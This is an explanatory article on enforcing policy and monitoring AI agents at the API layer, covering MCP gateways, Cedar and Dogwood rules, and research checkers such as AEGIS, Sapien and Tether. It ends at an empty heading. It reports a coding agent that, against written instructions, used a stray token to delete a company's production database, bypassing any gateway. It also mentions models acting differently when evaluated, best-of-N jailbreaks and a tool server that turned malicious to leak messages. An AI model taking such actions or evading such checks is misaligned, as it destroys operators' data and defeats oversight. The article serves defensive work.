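# Policy enforcement and real-time monitoring at the API layer of deployed AI systems

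## What can be observed and stopped at the API layer?

An application programming interface (API) is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another and get answers back. Many companies build products on large language models without running the models themselves. Their software sends text to an API operated by the model's developer or a cloud company, and the API returns the text the model generates. A model call is one request and its response.

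An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps. It calls the model through an API, and it also uses APIs to send requests, known as tool calls, to other systems such as databases, payment services and mail servers. The API layer consists of both sets of interfaces. Whoever controls a point in this layer can read, copy, change or block the calls that pass through that point.

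### From a complaint to a refund

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a tool as functionality that the developer tells the model it can use, such as issuing refunds for a lost order. The developer gives each tool a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it accepts. A tool call is model output that names a tool and fills in its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own", so the developer's program has to read the tool call, run the function and send the result back in the next model call.

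Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools. One looks up an order, one issues a refund, and one hands the conversation to an employee. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100 without approval, once per order and within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that a $48 lamp arrived broken.

1. The shop's website passes the message to the agent program, which makes a first model call. The call carries the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the definitions of the three tools.
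2. The model returns a tool call to look up order 4417. The agent program runs the lookup and gets the price and delivery date.
3. The agent program makes a second model call, which repeats everything so far and adds the lookup result. The model returns a tool call to refund 4,800 cents on order 4417.
4. The agent program sends that call to the payment system, which moves the money and returns a confirmation.
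5. A third model call carries the confirmation, and the model generates the reply that the customer reads.

Handling one broken lamp takes three model calls and two tool calls. The session's trace is the ordered record of these calls, with their arguments and results. The shop's software can still discard the refund call before the payment system receives it, because until then the call is only text. The shop can also limit what the call can specify. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the program takes the order number from the customer's logged-in account, nothing written in the chat can direct the refund to a stranger's order.

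Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the design described in *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the agent program is the host and opens a separate client for each server that offers tools. The host keeps the full conversation, and servers are supposed to receive only what they need. The shop's payment server would therefore get an order number and an amount. It could check that the amount does not exceed the price, but not whether the customer ever complained about a lamp.

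A company that wants to check all this in one place can use a gateway, a service that every call must pass through. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes that easier because each web request now carries the tool's name in a header, outside the body of the message. A gateway can block calls to the refund tool by reading only the header. Enforcing a $100 limit also requires the amount, which is normally in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a server mark an argument for copying into a header if it is text, a whole number or a true/false value, so the header could hold an amount given as 4,800 cents but not as the decimal number 48.00.

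In April 2026 Microsoft pointed out that MCP has no built-in step that evaluates policy before a call runs. The specification leaves security policy to the host and recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny tool calls. In the shop's case that person is the customer, who would approve the refund, so a confirmation prompt would do little to protect the shop.

The shop should write the $100 limit into the model's instructions, but it would be unwise to rely on those alone. Microsoft ran 60 test prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against a setup that relied only on written safety instructions, and measured a violation rate of 26.67%. This was a small in-house test by a company presenting its own enforcement toolkit, so the exact figure means little for other agents. But it does show that a model can fail to follow an instruction that a few lines of ordinary code would have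 enforced.

### Checks before the call and checks after it

Prevention stops a call before it takes effect. Detection finds a problem in the record of what happened. Correction repairs the damage or removes the cause, for instance when the shop reverses a payment or withdraws the agent's access to the refund tool.

An inline check finishes before the call proceeds, so it can prevent harm, but the customer waits while it runs. Out-of-band monitoring analyses records during or after the calls. It adds no delay and cannot stop the call it examines, though it can lead someone to stop a later one.

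InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a demonstration system that monitors an agent's requests and can block them. When an agent asks to change some servers, the gateway checks the request's format, adds the agent's identity and passes both to a policy engine, which evaluates the call against written rules. If the engine denies the request, the gateway returns an error and nothing runs. If the engine approves it, the request joins a queue and then runs in a short-lived isolated environment. Each stage also produces records for later inspection. The design aims for a policy decision in under 100 milliseconds, on the reasoning that teams will bypass a slow gateway.

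Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many API calls. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each variation may look merely odd on its own. Comparing them requires stored traffic, which is why Anthropic says it has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models since June 2026.

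A rule such as "no refund above $100" gives the same answer every time. A check for fraud has to estimate, and it will sometimes be wrong. Typically it gives each case a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system raises a flag. Take an invented month in which the shop receives 10,000 refund requests, 100 of them fraudulent:

| Threshold | Fraud flagged | Fraud missed | Honest requests flagged | Honest requests passed | Recall | False positive rate |
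|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 99 | 9,801 | 70% | 1% |

Recall is the share of real violations that the check flags, here 90 out of 100 at the lower threshold. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Raising the threshold lowers both. At the lower threshold, 495 of the 585 flags (85%) fall on honest customers, because the base rate of fraud is only 1% of all requests. The better threshold depends on what happens after a flag. The lower one would turn away 495 people with genuine complaints if flagged requests are refused automatically, or require 585 reviews a month if they go to an employee.

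### Who can see and stop what

Up to four parties may handle the lamp conversation.

| Party | What it receives | What it can stop | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider, called directly | Every model call in full, including tool results that the agent sends back | A model call, or the account's access | The code of the shop's tools, and proof that a tool really ran |
| Cloud platform that hosts the model | The same model calls | The same | The same |
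| Reseller between shop and provider | Every model call it forwards | Any call it forwards | The tools, and the provider's internal systems |
| The shop | Model calls, tool calls, results, customer and payment records | Any model call before sending it, and any tool call that its own software runs | How the provider serves the model, and traffic from other companies |

Only the shop can see both halves of the path and stop the refund itself. If the provider blocked the third model call, the shop's customer would get no reply, but the shop would already have refunded the $48. The provider, however, can compare traffic from thousands of its own customers, so it may recognize an attack that the shop encounters only once.

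A company has less control over tools that run on Anthropic's own servers. Anthropic offers such versions of web search, web fetching and code execution. The company can leave them switched off, but once a tool is on, its work is usually complete before the response reaches the company's program. The company's own gateway can therefore normally detect each search only after it has happened.

When a company uses a model through a cloud platform, the contract determines who keeps an agent's traffic and who can read it, and the terms vary by product and change over time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with an exemption for eligible enterprise customers until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, it keeps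 only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged. It does not share the retained data with the developers. The terms were different in June 2026, when InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, where people might review them. Anthropic still holds the retained data of companies that buy the same models through another product, Claude Platform on AWS.

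AWS may block a request inline and return an error when it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in images, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not answer questions about them. Customers can also set their accounts to forbid all retention, and AWS then blocks calls to models that require it. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under no-retention agreements.

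A reseller buys access from a provider and sells it to its own customers. If the reseller uses its own account, the provider sees all the traffic under the reseller's name and may not know that those customers exist, which makes it harder to tell one misbehaving customer from the rest. The customers also rely on the reseller to tell them which model answered.

### Why testing before release is not enough

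The shop will presumably test its agent before opening it to customers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) gives several reasons to keep measuring afterwards. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, while real users bring situations that the tests didn't cover. A model can respond differently to the same input. Some models have also shown signs of detecting that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

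The tools an agent uses can also change after they are installed. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious tool server to an agent that also had access to WhatsApp messages. The server presented a harmless tool description at installation, so a test that day would have found nothing wrong. After its second use, the server switched to a malicious description, and the agent then exposed the user's messages.

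Rao and colleagues wrote their report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They define post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. The definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out wider matters such as the economy. Within it they distinguish six categories, which look like this for the refund agent:

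| Category | What it asks | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of valid claims that end in the right refund |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed calls |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand why a claim failed |
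| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Messages that try to talk the agent into a refund |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Refunds that consumer law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on shoppers and staff across many shops |

API calls and traces give the most direct evidence about functionality, operations and security. They show much less about what customers understood, and almost nothing about effects across a whole industry.

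The categories come from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, including about 200 experts from outside government, and two reviewers sorted their statements by theme. The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Attendees said it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do after detecting an anomaly. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the study, calls monitoring in the AI sector "vast and fragmented". The organisers took notes but did not record the sessions, and the literature search ended in June 2025, before much of the current gateway software existed. The report is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult at that time, but the study did not test how well any monitoring method works.

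### What never passes through the API layer

A gateway covers only the traffic routed through it. If a shop employee pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a personal account, the shop has no record of it. One workshop attendee in Rao and colleagues raised this problem of not knowing who uses which systems on personal devices. A gateway can also miss model calls made by outside suppliers' applications. If the shop's helpdesk software has its own AI features, for example, those calls leave from the supplier's servers.

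Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without an outside API. A company can put a gateway in front of its own copy, but the model's developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines or recall copies that have been downloaded.

A tool can also start a program that does far more than the call shows. Suppose the shop adds a tool that runs scripts, and the agent calls it to "reconcile orders". The gateway handles one call containing one script name. The script might then read the whole customer database, or contact the payment system a thousand times without going through the gateway. NSA therefore recommends that operators confine each tool with the operating system's isolation features and filter outgoing connections at the network.

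Calls that pass through the API layer may still leave a poor record. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or only minimal operational data, because the protocol leaves logging to implementers. The agency recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, plus a cryptographic fingerprint of the result where feasible. Even with such a log, the shop would have to compare the refund agent's trace with the bank's records to know that the $48 arrived, because the confirmation in the trace is only text that the payment system returned.

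## How does a gateway decide whether a call may proceed?

The shop's agent has produced a tool call to refund 4,800 cents on order 4417. Suppose the call first goes to a gateway that the shop has put in front of its payment system. The gateway checks who is calling, what the caller's credentials allow, how many calls they have made recently, and whether the arguments have the right form. It then applies the shop's own rules. Depending on the result, it allows the call, denies it, or holds it for a person to approve, and it logs what happened. Products order these steps differently, and some leave one or two out.

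### Credentials

The call arrives with an access token, a piece of signed data that identifies the caller. (This is unrelated to the "tokens" model providers use to measure text.) Because the gateway checks the signature, the model can't change who the caller is by generating different text. The shop's token should identify both the agent and the customer it is acting for. If the agent used the same key for every customer, the gateway could not determine which customer the refund was for.

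A token also has an audience (the server it is meant for), a scope (what the holder may do), and usually an expiry time. The shop should reject a refund call if the token has expired, is meant for another server, or has a scope that covers looking up orders but not paying refunds. In MCP, a separate authorization server issues the token. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, the tool server must then check the token and apply its local policy.

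WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes the tokens in the July 2026 version of MCP as short-lived and limited to a single server. A thief who copied the token for the order system could not use it to move money, provided the payment server checks that the token was issued for it (the token's "audience"). According to WorkOS, many servers still omit that check. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the mechanism optional. Tool servers that run on the same machine as the agent don't use it and instead take their credentials from that machine's settings. An agent that can run commands there may be able to read those credentials.

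An agent that works for hours may outlast a short-lived access token, so the client may need a refresh token to get new ones. The client may also turn out to lack a permission partway through the task. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July 2026 version tells clients to keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for more. That avoids breaking the task, but it also lets the agent's access grow as the task goes on.

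### Rate limits, spending limits and arguments

A rate limit caps how many calls a caller can make in a given time. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes limits for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's service for running agents. An operator can group traffic by attributes such as customer or tool, and a call must satisfy every limit that applies to it. Setting a caller's rate to zero blocks the caller within about 30 seconds.

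These limits count requests per second or per minute, so the shop could not use them to allow three refunds a day. Even a limit of one refund a minute would let a single account make 1,440 a day, worth up to $144,000 at the shop's maximum of $100 each, if nothing else stopped them. A daily cap on money needs a rule that keeps a running total.

Limits on model spending are less exact because nobody knows the length of a response until the model has finished it. Agentgateway, another gateway, lets operators cap the amount of text a user or key may send and receive, which is what most model providers charge for. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, the AgentCore gateway estimates the input beforehand, records the actual total afterwards, and can temporarily exceed the budget in between. A customer who starts several long conversations at once could therefore exceed the budget.

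Next, the gateway checks the arguments against the tool's schema. The refund tool requires an order number and a whole number of cents, so a call with no amount fails. A call to refund 480,000 cents ($4,800) for a lamp passes, because the schema checks the form of the amount but not whether it is plausible. The shop could add a maximum to the schema, but a limit that depends on the customer or the delivery date needs a policy.

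### A refund policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for writing access rules, which AWS developed and uses in AgentCore. Each request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource on which the action operates, and a context with other details such as the amount. Each rule either permits or forbids. Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining them:

1. If any forbid rule matches the request, deny it.
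2. Otherwise, if any permit rule matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

The order in which the rules appear makes no difference. Here are two of the shop's rules in simplified Cedar:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"customer-service",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount_cents <= 10000 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
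)
when { context.days_since_delivery > 30 };
```

Three calls from the customer-service agent give these results:

| Refund | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48, delivered 6 days ago | Matches | Does not match | Allow |
| $140, delivered 6 days ago | Does not match | Does not match | Deny, since no rule permits it |
| $48, delivered 45 days ago | Matches | Matches | Deny, since forbid overrides permit |

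A refund of exactly $100 passes because the first rule uses "less than or equal to". This boundary is easy to get wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a limit of "$500 or less", but its code permits only amounts below 500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. The shop's rule also has a gap, since it would pass a negative amount unless the schema excludes it.

The model fills in the amount for the first condition, while the shop's software should take the delivery date for the second from the order database. In AgentCore, a custom function called an interceptor can add such data because the gateway runs it before the Cedar policy, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors*, a repost of an AWS article. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* notes that a model cannot alter data from the access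 token but does write the tool's arguments. Yet one of the article's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order date that the model supplies as an argument. If a customer talked the model into entering a later date, the refund would pass.

If the order database is down and the interceptor leaves out the number of days, the forbid rule produces an error. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, but the permit rule still matches, so the shop pays the refund on the lamp it delivered 45 days ago. Cedar's designers considered denying every request when a rule fails, but they worried that a mistake in one new policy could stop an application with 100 working ones. Skipping is still the only mode in Cedar's source code.

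The shop can avoid this in two ways. Cedar reports which rules failed, so the software that calls Cedar can deny the call if any did. Or the shop can move the 30-day condition into the permit rule. An error there removes the permission, so Cedar denies the call by default.

Because forbid rules override permit rules, they can also serve as an emergency stop. AWS gives the example of a forbid rule with no conditions, which blocks every tool call through the gateway.

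Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests. Because of these restrictions, an analysis tool can translate a set of rules into mathematical formulas and check them before they go live. *Cedar (2024)*, the paper that introduced the language, reports proofs of important properties of Cedar's design in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund to a gold customer, and the tool finds the conflict. It can also compare two versions of a policy and report which actions the new version permits more broadly. It cannot detect a limit the shop did not intend, such as $1,000 written instead of $100.

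Cedar's lack of memory of earlier calls is a problem for the shop's third rule, which allows only one refund per order. If the agent sends the same $48 call twice, Cedar returns the same decision both times. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, an extension for rules that depend on earlier calls. Customers now write AgentCore policies in Dogwood, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, and existing Cedar rules work in it without changes.

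### Deciding and enforcing are separate

The policy engine decides whether a call may proceed, and the gateway enforces that decision. Security engineers call the engine the policy decision point and the gateway the policy enforcement point. Separating them lets a company change its rules without rewriting every agent and tool, but it also means the gateway could fail to enforce a correct decision.

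AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that an AgentCore gateway acts on the engine's decision in "enforce" mode and only records it in "log only" mode. An operator can also put a single rule in log-only mode while enforcing the others. The shop might test its 30-day rule that way for a few weeks. AgentCore counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed, so the shop could see how many customers the rule would turn away before enforcing it. The risk is that someone leaves the whole gateway in log-only mode, so the gateway records correct denials but the shop still pays the refunds.

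A denial can also fail because of its format. Nirmata's *Policy Driven Authorization for AI Agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* (2026) connects a different policy engine to the AgentCore gateway through an interceptor. When a call is denied, the interceptor must return only a response. If it also includes the original request, the gateway may ignore the denial and run the call. Nirmata sells policy software, but this warning concerns an integration it built. To test for this fault, the shop should send a refund that its rules forbid and check that no money moves, since reading the engine's decision would not reveal the problem.

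### Where three products put the check

AgentCore's gateway sits between the agent and its remote tools. AWS made AgentCore's policy feature generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Once an operator attaches a policy engine in enforce mode, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, so an engine with no rules blocks everything. The gateway also gives the agent a list of tools that leaves out any the rules would always deny, so the model is less likely to waste attempts on them.

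Google's Agent Gateway has a similar position but a wider scope. *What's new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (Clark, 2026) describes it as a central control point for all of an agent's interactions. Operators can write access conditions in Google's existing permission system or state rules in ordinary language. A separate service, Model Armor, screens traffic inline for data leaks and for prompt injection, which is text meant to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. In the same July 2026 announcement, Google made Agent Identity generally available. It gives each agent its own identity and ties the agent's access to the environment it runs in, which should make a stolen token less useful elsewhere.

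Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that a company runs between its MCP client and the tool servers. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model receives them, checks each call against rules, and inspects what the tool returns. The rules can be written in Cedar or two other formats, and the toolkit can allow a call, deny it or require a person's approval. Cedar itself returns only allow or deny, so a product that uses it has to add the approval option. Microsoft reports that evaluating typical rules takes less than a millisecond. As of April 2026, the toolkit was a public preview and evaluated each call only in isolation.

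### What a research system measured

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built AEGIS, a checker that hooks into the agent program itself. When the model returns a tool call, AEGIS suspends the agent and sends the call to a gateway. The gateway first extracts all the text in the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares that text with 22 patterns for threats such as database attacks and attempts to read password files, and finally applies any policies the operator has written. AEGIS holds a high-risk call for up to five minutes for a person to review.

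In a test of 1,000 calls on a local installation, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. These figures cover the round trip to the gateway, so they aren't comparable with Microsoft's figure, which covers only rule evaluation. A customer would hardly notice either delay, since a model often takes a second or more to respond. A gateway in a distant data centre would add a longer delay.

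AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. The researchers assembled the attacks from documented techniques, the same sort of material the patterns are designed to catch, and they acknowledge that the system may miss new variants. The perfect score therefore shows little more than that the patterns work on known attacks. In daily use, most flags would probably be false alarms, as with the shop's fraud check. If one call in 1,000 were an attack and AEGIS caught them all, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each real attack.

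AEGIS also allows a call unless something in it looks dangerous or breaks a policy, whereas Cedar denies a call unless a rule permits it. A well-formed request for a $4,800 refund contains no attack pattern, so the shop would still need to write its own refund limit to block it. AgentSpec and Progent, two other research systems that check tool calls, are closer to Cedar because they give operators a language for writing rules about what an agent may do.

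### A valid token and a deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the company's side. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credentials problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

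To do that, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains. The agent used it to send a single delete request directly to Railway's API, which erased the production data in nine seconds. The backups appeared to have been deleted too, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

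Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane on the main point, that the request carried a valid token and the API ran it. But Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

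Most of the checks in this section would have allowed the agent's request to delete the volume. The token was genuine, one request does not exceed a rate limit, and the volume's identifier had the right form. Crane says the project's written instructions prohibited destructive actions, but the agent deleted the volume anyway. A strict Cedar policy at an MCP gateway would not have stopped the request either, because the agent bypassed MCP and used curl, a command-line program for sending web requests. AEGIS might have flagged the command if someone had connected it to the agent's command-line tool, since its patterns include curl commands with a web address.

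Railway's own API was the reliable place to enforce a rule, because the request had to pass through it. A token for managing domains should permit only changes to domains. With that limit, an API that denies by default would have refused the deletion. Railway's narrower tokens would have helped only in part, because an operator can restrict them to a single project or environment but not to particular operations. A token for staging would presumably have been unable to delete the production volume. But if Crane needed to manage production domains, a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete it.

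Railway has since changed the API so that customers can undo a deletion within 48 hours, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The same request would still take the database offline, but the customer could restore it without waiting for Railway.

### Making every call pass the gateway

The PocketOS agent had a route around any gateway its owner might have installed. AWS limits its guarantee to traffic through the AgentCore gateway, and Yuan and colleagues say AEGIS cannot stop direct API calls. A company therefore has to close the other routes itself.

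For the shop, this mostly means keeping the payment system's key away from the agent. If only the gateway holds the key, an agent that finds the payment system's address still can't issue a refund. The payment system can also refuse connections from anywhere except the gateway. The shop should also search the agent's machine for old keys, since a key left in one forgotten file could let the agent bypass the gateway. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on disk, and writes that with it "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the agent could still find an older token elsewhere on the machine, as an agent did at PocketOS.

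### When the policy engine fails

Because every call passes through one point, a fault there affects every call. If the policy engine crashes or takes too long to respond, the gateway can either block the calls it cannot check (failing closed) or let them through (failing open).

AgentCore's rate limits fail open by default, and AWS warns customers not to rely on them alone for security. Failing open is reasonable for a control that mainly protects servers from overload, since a short gap does little harm. For the policy engine, AWS's *Errors* lists separate codes for a denial and an internal failure. The shop's program should treat them differently, or the agent may tell a customer with a valid claim that the shop has refused it. *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* (Jinno, 2025) describes a case from the preview version in which policy evaluation failed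 and the gateway returned an error when asked for its list of tools. The gateway failed closed in that case, but one developer's experience with a preview doesn't establish how the current service behaves in every kind of failure.

For refunds, failing closed is the better choice. The shop's 10,000 requests a month come to about 14 an hour, so a two-hour outage would delay around 28 customers, and the agent could pass them to an employee. If the gateway failed open, those 28 refunds would have no limit on their amount. There could also be far more than 28, because anyone who learned of the weakness would have a reason to overload the policy engine. Failing closed is harder to justify when blocking a call could cause serious harm, such as when an agent asks to shut off an overheating machine. The operator could keep a small set of emergency rules inside the gateway so that it can still approve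 the shutdown when the main engine is unavailable.

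## How can a rule take account of what an agent did earlier?

Cedar cannot enforce the shop's limit of one refund per order because it has no memory of earlier calls. The shop needs a stateful policy, whose decision depends on earlier actions as well as the current call. InfoQ lists other constraints of this kind that teams want, such as getting approval before acting or not contacting outsiders after reading confidential data.

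Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example in which a harmless command and a harmful one are identical. A company's agent may upload a status report to an outside website, but it must never send out the company's inventory file. The agent runs three commands:

1. It uploads the report.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again, using exactly the same command as in step 1.

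Step 1 is harmless, and step 3 leaks the inventory. A policy that checks one command at a time has to allow both uploads or block both. It could block the copying instead, but the company wants the agent to work with the inventory locally.

The two main ways for a policy to tell the uploads apart are to restrict the order of calls and to track where the data went.

### Restricting the order of calls

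A rule in Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, can set conditions on earlier calls, but only those in the same "policy session", according to AWS's *Temporal policies*.

Sapien, a research system from Google, instead describes the whole permitted sequence of tool calls. It builds on regular expressions, which programmers normally use to describe patterns in text, such as "three digits, then a letter". In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a dot means "then", a plus sign "or", and an asterisk "any number of times". Another operator lets the steps of two jobs interleave in any order. A policy can also store the arguments and result of one call under a name and compare later calls with them.

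Here is a rule, in simplified Sapien notation, that makes the shop's agent check an order before refunding it:

```
look_up_order@order .
issue_refund(order_id     = PREDICATE(same_order),
             amount_cents = PREDICATE(within_limit))

def same_order(x):
    return x == order.args["order_id"]

def within_limit(x):
    return 0 < x <= min(order.result["price_cents"], 10000)
```

The first line requires a lookup and stores it as `order`. The refund must then be for the same order, and for no more than the price or $100, whichever is lower. Suppose the agent proposes these calls one after another:

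| Proposed call | What the engine has stored | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 4,800 cents on order 4417 | Nothing | Deny, since the lookup must come first |
| Look up order 4417 | Nothing | Allow, and store the order number and price |
| Refund 4,800 cents on order 4471 | Order 4417, 4,800 cents | Deny, since the order differs |
| Refund 4,800 cents on order 4417 | Order 4417, 4,800 cents | Allow |
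| Refund 4,800 cents on order 4417 | Order 4417, refund done | Deny, since the pattern has ended |

Sapien includes the failed condition in each denial it sends the agent, so an agent that skipped the lookup can do it and try again.

Sometimes a call fits the pattern in more than one place. If a customer complains about a lamp and a kettle, the policy may allow two lookups and two refunds in any order. The first lookup could belong to either job, so the engine keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored values, and drops one when a later call contradicts it. It denies a call only if none of the remaining possibilities permits it.

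The rule above stops a second refund within one conversation. But a Sapien policy covers a single task, so a customer who starts a new chat tomorrow also starts a new policy. Dogwood's session limit could cause the same problem. To enforce one refund per order permanently, the shop should look up past refunds in its payment records and pass the result to the policy engine.

The shop should also write the rule itself. In Sapien's normal use, a language model writes a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Outside documents can't change the policy because the model never sees them. But the design relies on the user's request being trustworthy, which makes sense for a personal assistant and much less for a shop whose users are asking it for money.

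### How much Sapien's policies rule out

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controls the agent completely, then tested whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They used two collections of test tasks, AgentDojo with 97 short tasks and Toolathlon with 108 longer ones. For comparison, they had models write a simple list of allowed tools for each task.

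| Test | Pairs of task and attacker's goal | Ruled out by a tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

In Toolathlon, the researchers chose attack goals that need the same tools as the user's task, so a list of allowed tools is little help, and conditions on the arguments and order of calls matter more. More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible in each collection depended on the meaning of some text. For example, a policy can require an email to go to Alice, but ordinary code cannot judge whether the summary in it is honest. Sapien can ask a language model to judge this, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool any such check.

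On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien finished only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. Sapien had a larger effect on speed. In the full Toolathlon test, writing a policy took 148 seconds on average, and the mean time per task rose from 548 to 679 seconds. A fixed rule like the shop's would avoid most of this delay, because the checks that don't call a model take less than a millisecond.

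### Labels that follow the data

Rules about sequences work less well for the upload example. Sistla and colleagues show that a Dogwood rule can block step 3 if the agent's copying tool names the source and the destination. But if the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the rule no longer matches, and the company needs another rule for chains of two copies. With three kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to three copies would take 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns, and a chain of four would still get through. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory. That would catch every chain but also block a harmless file copied from a public template.

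Information-flow control avoids this by attaching a label to the data and updating it as the data moves. Tether, a system from Google DeepMind and university researchers, uses four levels of confidentiality in its main policy:

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

When data from several sources is combined, the result gets the highest of their labels. A copied file takes the label of its source. The company marks the inventory Sensitive, leaves the report Public, and writes one rule, which permits an upload only if the file's label is Public. The three commands then give these results:

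| Command | Report's label before | Check | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Public ≤ Public is true | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | No rule restricts copying | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Sensitive | Sensitive ≤ Public is false | Deny | Sensitive |

If the agent first copies sensitive data into a temporary file, that file becomes Sensitive, and so does any file copied from it. The same rule therefore works for a chain of any length, and a file copied from a public template stays Public. A label can also be lowered when the sensitive content is gone. If the agent overwrote the report with the public template, the report would normally become Public again.

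A second kind of label records whether data comes from a trusted source, with Trusted below Untrusted. Tether combines each kind separately, so merging a file labelled (Sensitive, Trusted) with one labelled (Public, Untrusted) gives (Sensitive, Untrusted). The trust label lets a rule keep text from an unknown website out of an important settings file, even if the text isn't confidential.

The agent has a label too. When a command displays a file, the file's content enters the model's context (the text the model works from), and the agent's label rises to match the file's if it was lower. Whatever the agent writes afterwards gets at least the agent's label, since the model might repeat what it has read. Copying a file without displaying it leaves the agent's label unchanged. Tether's fuller upload rule checks the higher of the file's label and the agent's. If the agent had displayed the inventory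 before step 1, that rule would have blocked even the first upload.

### Tracing influence across several agents

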